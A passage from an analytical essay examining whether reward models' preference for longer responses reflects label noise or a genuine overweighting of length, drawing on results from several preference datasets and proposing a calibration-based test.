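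The correlation between length and reward can be much lower. It was 0.31 in *PIKA* (2025), which used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The reward model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. By the same conversion, a correlation of 0.31 means that the longer response would get the higher reward in about 60% of pairs, which is within the range of rates at which humans prefer the longer response. But the correlation pools responses to different prompts, and *PIKA* doesn't compare it with human labels.

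### Evidence that noise does not explain

Balancing the training data by length makes the longer response win in 50% of pairs, so the noise calculation predicts that the model will no longer favor length. This is roughly what happened on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, which implies that the longer response still scored higher in about 71% of pairs, and label noise can't produce that preference from evenly split data.

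RLCD's labels come from an automatic procedure, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on human choices. The reward model may also have been rewarding detail rather than length itself. It would help to count how often it picks the longer response in held-out balanced pairs, because a preference for length there couldn't come from the labels.

The data augmentation experiment is evidence from human labels. Adding pairs with off-topic rejected responses cut the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35, while pair accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. The noise calculation predicts that the new model would pick the longer response 73% of the time, but a correlation of 0.35 implies only 61%. A model can therefore predict the WebGPT labels this well without its scores following length as closely as the original model's did. The result doesn't prove that the original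 model overused length on the dataset's own pairs, since both correlations were measured on new responses.

The noise explanation fits counterfactual pairs less well. In the pairs Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time and reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time. Random errors in people's votes pull their rate toward 50%, so a model that removed the noise should pick the longer version in fewer than 33.7% of pairs. Random errors in the model could raise its rate to 50% but not above it.

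How strong this evidence is depends on several details:

- The models' 60.1% is only just distinguishable from 50%, so it is less certain that models and people lean in opposite directions than that they differ.
- People could declare a tie, and the scoring counted a pair as a preference for the longer version only if most votes favored it. The models had no such option. If a third of the pairs had ended without a majority for either version, counting those as half would raise people's rate to about 50%. Matching the models' 60.1% would take more than half of the pairs.
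- The raters had not labeled the training data, so a gap between models and raters isn't automatically a gap between models and their labels. For length, however, the training labels lean the same way as the raters.
- GPT-4o wrote both versions. Ordinary long responses usually contain more information, and a model that learned to reward length for that reason could fail on padding it had rarely seen in training.

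Under the last possibility, the reward model would have learned the pattern in its labels correctly but applied it where it no longer holds. That would be a fault in the model, though not quite the one in the common argument.

Training can also exaggerate a pattern in the data. Leino and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual training method, gives weak features too much weight when there is too little data. This excess shrinks as data is added. Unlike the unavoidable kind, this amplification can often be removed without losing accuracy. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with artificial biases and found amplification mainly when the biased feature was easier to recognize than the class the model was meant to predict. Length is much easier to recognize than quality, so reward models may have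 the same problem, although neither study tested them.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare how often the labels favor the longer response with the model's average predicted probability that the longer response wins, using the same held-out pairs for both. It would not replace that probability with a correlation or a count of how often the model ranks the longer response first. In the thought experiment, both figures would be 56%.

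The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that responses the model gives a 70% chance should win about 70% of the time. For each pair, let m be the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. Researchers could then fit

P(longer response chosen) = σ(s × m + δ)

The factor s corrects a model that is too confident or too cautious in general. The constant δ shows whether the model's scores are too high or too low for longer responses in particular. If δ is zero, length has the right weight on average. If it is negative, longer responses win less often than their scores predict, so the model gives length too much weight. Letting δ grow with the difference in length would show whether the excess is larger for much longer responses.

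A simpler check is to report the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs where it picks the longer response and pairs where it picks the shorter one. The comparison works best among pairs with similar predicted probabilities. If the model gave its picks a 70% chance of winning, but the longer picks won 62% of the time and the shorter ones 78%, it would be overrating length. Without this grouping, a model can overrate length somewhat and still be equally accurate on both kinds of picks, because the best predictor should usually be slightly more accurate on its longer picks.

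Two studies ran parts of this test, though neither reports calibrated probabilities.

### Held-out pairs from HH-RLHF

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy for HH-RLHF on about 5,000 held-out pairs. Their overall accuracies are more consistent with the longer response winning in about 56% of pairs than in the 58% they state, perhaps because some pairs had equal lengths. The table shows results under both rates for the models without length correction. Its last two columns come from the noise calculation and the bell-curve model of the best predictor.

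| Reward model | Assumed longer-wins rate | Longer picks | Expected from noise | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 69% | 64% |
| Gemma2-9B | 58% | 69% | 74% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 64% | 65% | 60% |
| Gemma2-9B | 56% | 68% | 68% | 63% |

Neither model picked the longer response more often than the noise calculation predicts. With the 58% rate, both models were about four points more accurate when they picked the longer response than when they picked the shorter one (72% versus 68% for Qwen, 68% versus 64% for Gemma). With the 56% rate, each model was almost equally accurate in both cases.

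The models exceeded the best predictor by about 1 to 6 points. They exceeded the labels themselves by 7 to 12 points, so part of that larger gap, and possibly most of it, is unavoidable. The remainder is modest and depends on the bell-curve assumption, but is compatible with some real overuse of length.

### The same summaries judged by people and a reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how often human labelers and reward models preferred the longer of two summaries. Both summaries in each pair came from the same language model at the same settings, so differences between models can't explain the results. The reward model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on the TL;DR comparisons, but not on the news summaries in the last row.

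| Source of the summaries | Labelers prefer longer | Reward model prefers longer | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, small supervised model | 54.4% | 54.3% | 61% |
| Reddit posts, larger supervised model | 56.9% | 60.3% | 68% |
| Reddit posts, model trained with human feedback | 55.8% | 59.8% | 74% |
| News articles, supervised model | 62.4% | 64.7% | 88% |

The reward model preferred the longer summary more often than the labelers did, but by at most four percentage points, and only the difference in the second row is clearly larger than chance would explain. Its preference for length was also well below the limit given by the noise calculation. On news articles, the figures imply that the model agreed with the labelers about 72% of the time when it picked the longer summary and only 56% of the time when it picked the shorter one. It could have predicted those labels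 better by choosing the longer summary more often.

The standard errors are larger for the reward model than for the labelers in the first two rows and equal in the last two, so the model probably scored only some of the pairs in the first two rows. Still, this is the most closely matched comparison of labels and model in any of these studies, and the model's bias is little or no larger than the labelers'.

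If noise hides a stronger shared preference for length, the majority vote of several labelers should favor length more than a single labeler does. The paper reports that the majority vote in groups of at least three people favored the longer response in 60.6%, 55.0%, 80.0% and 57.5% of pairs, in the order of the table. Two of these figures are higher than for single labelers and two are lower, with standard errors of 4 to 9 points. Having larger groups of labelers judge the same pairs could test the noise explanation directly.

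A second experiment in the paper did find a length bias in the same reward model. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared each edited version with its original without knowing which was which.

| Effect of the edit | People prefer the edited version | Reward model prefers the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |

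The reward model accepted improvements that made the text longer as often as people did, but it accepted fewer of those that made it shorter. (The main text gives slightly different figures for shorter edits, 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.) If the model had only made more random mistakes than people did, it would have accepted fewer improvements of both kinds. Noise in people's votes can't explain the result either, because removing that noise should raise the acceptance of shorter improvements above 76%.

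The two experiments are compatible. Two sampled summaries differ in many ways, so the reward model can usually rely on something other than length. A summary and a slightly edited version of it differ in fewer ways, so even a modest bonus for length can decide which one scores higher.
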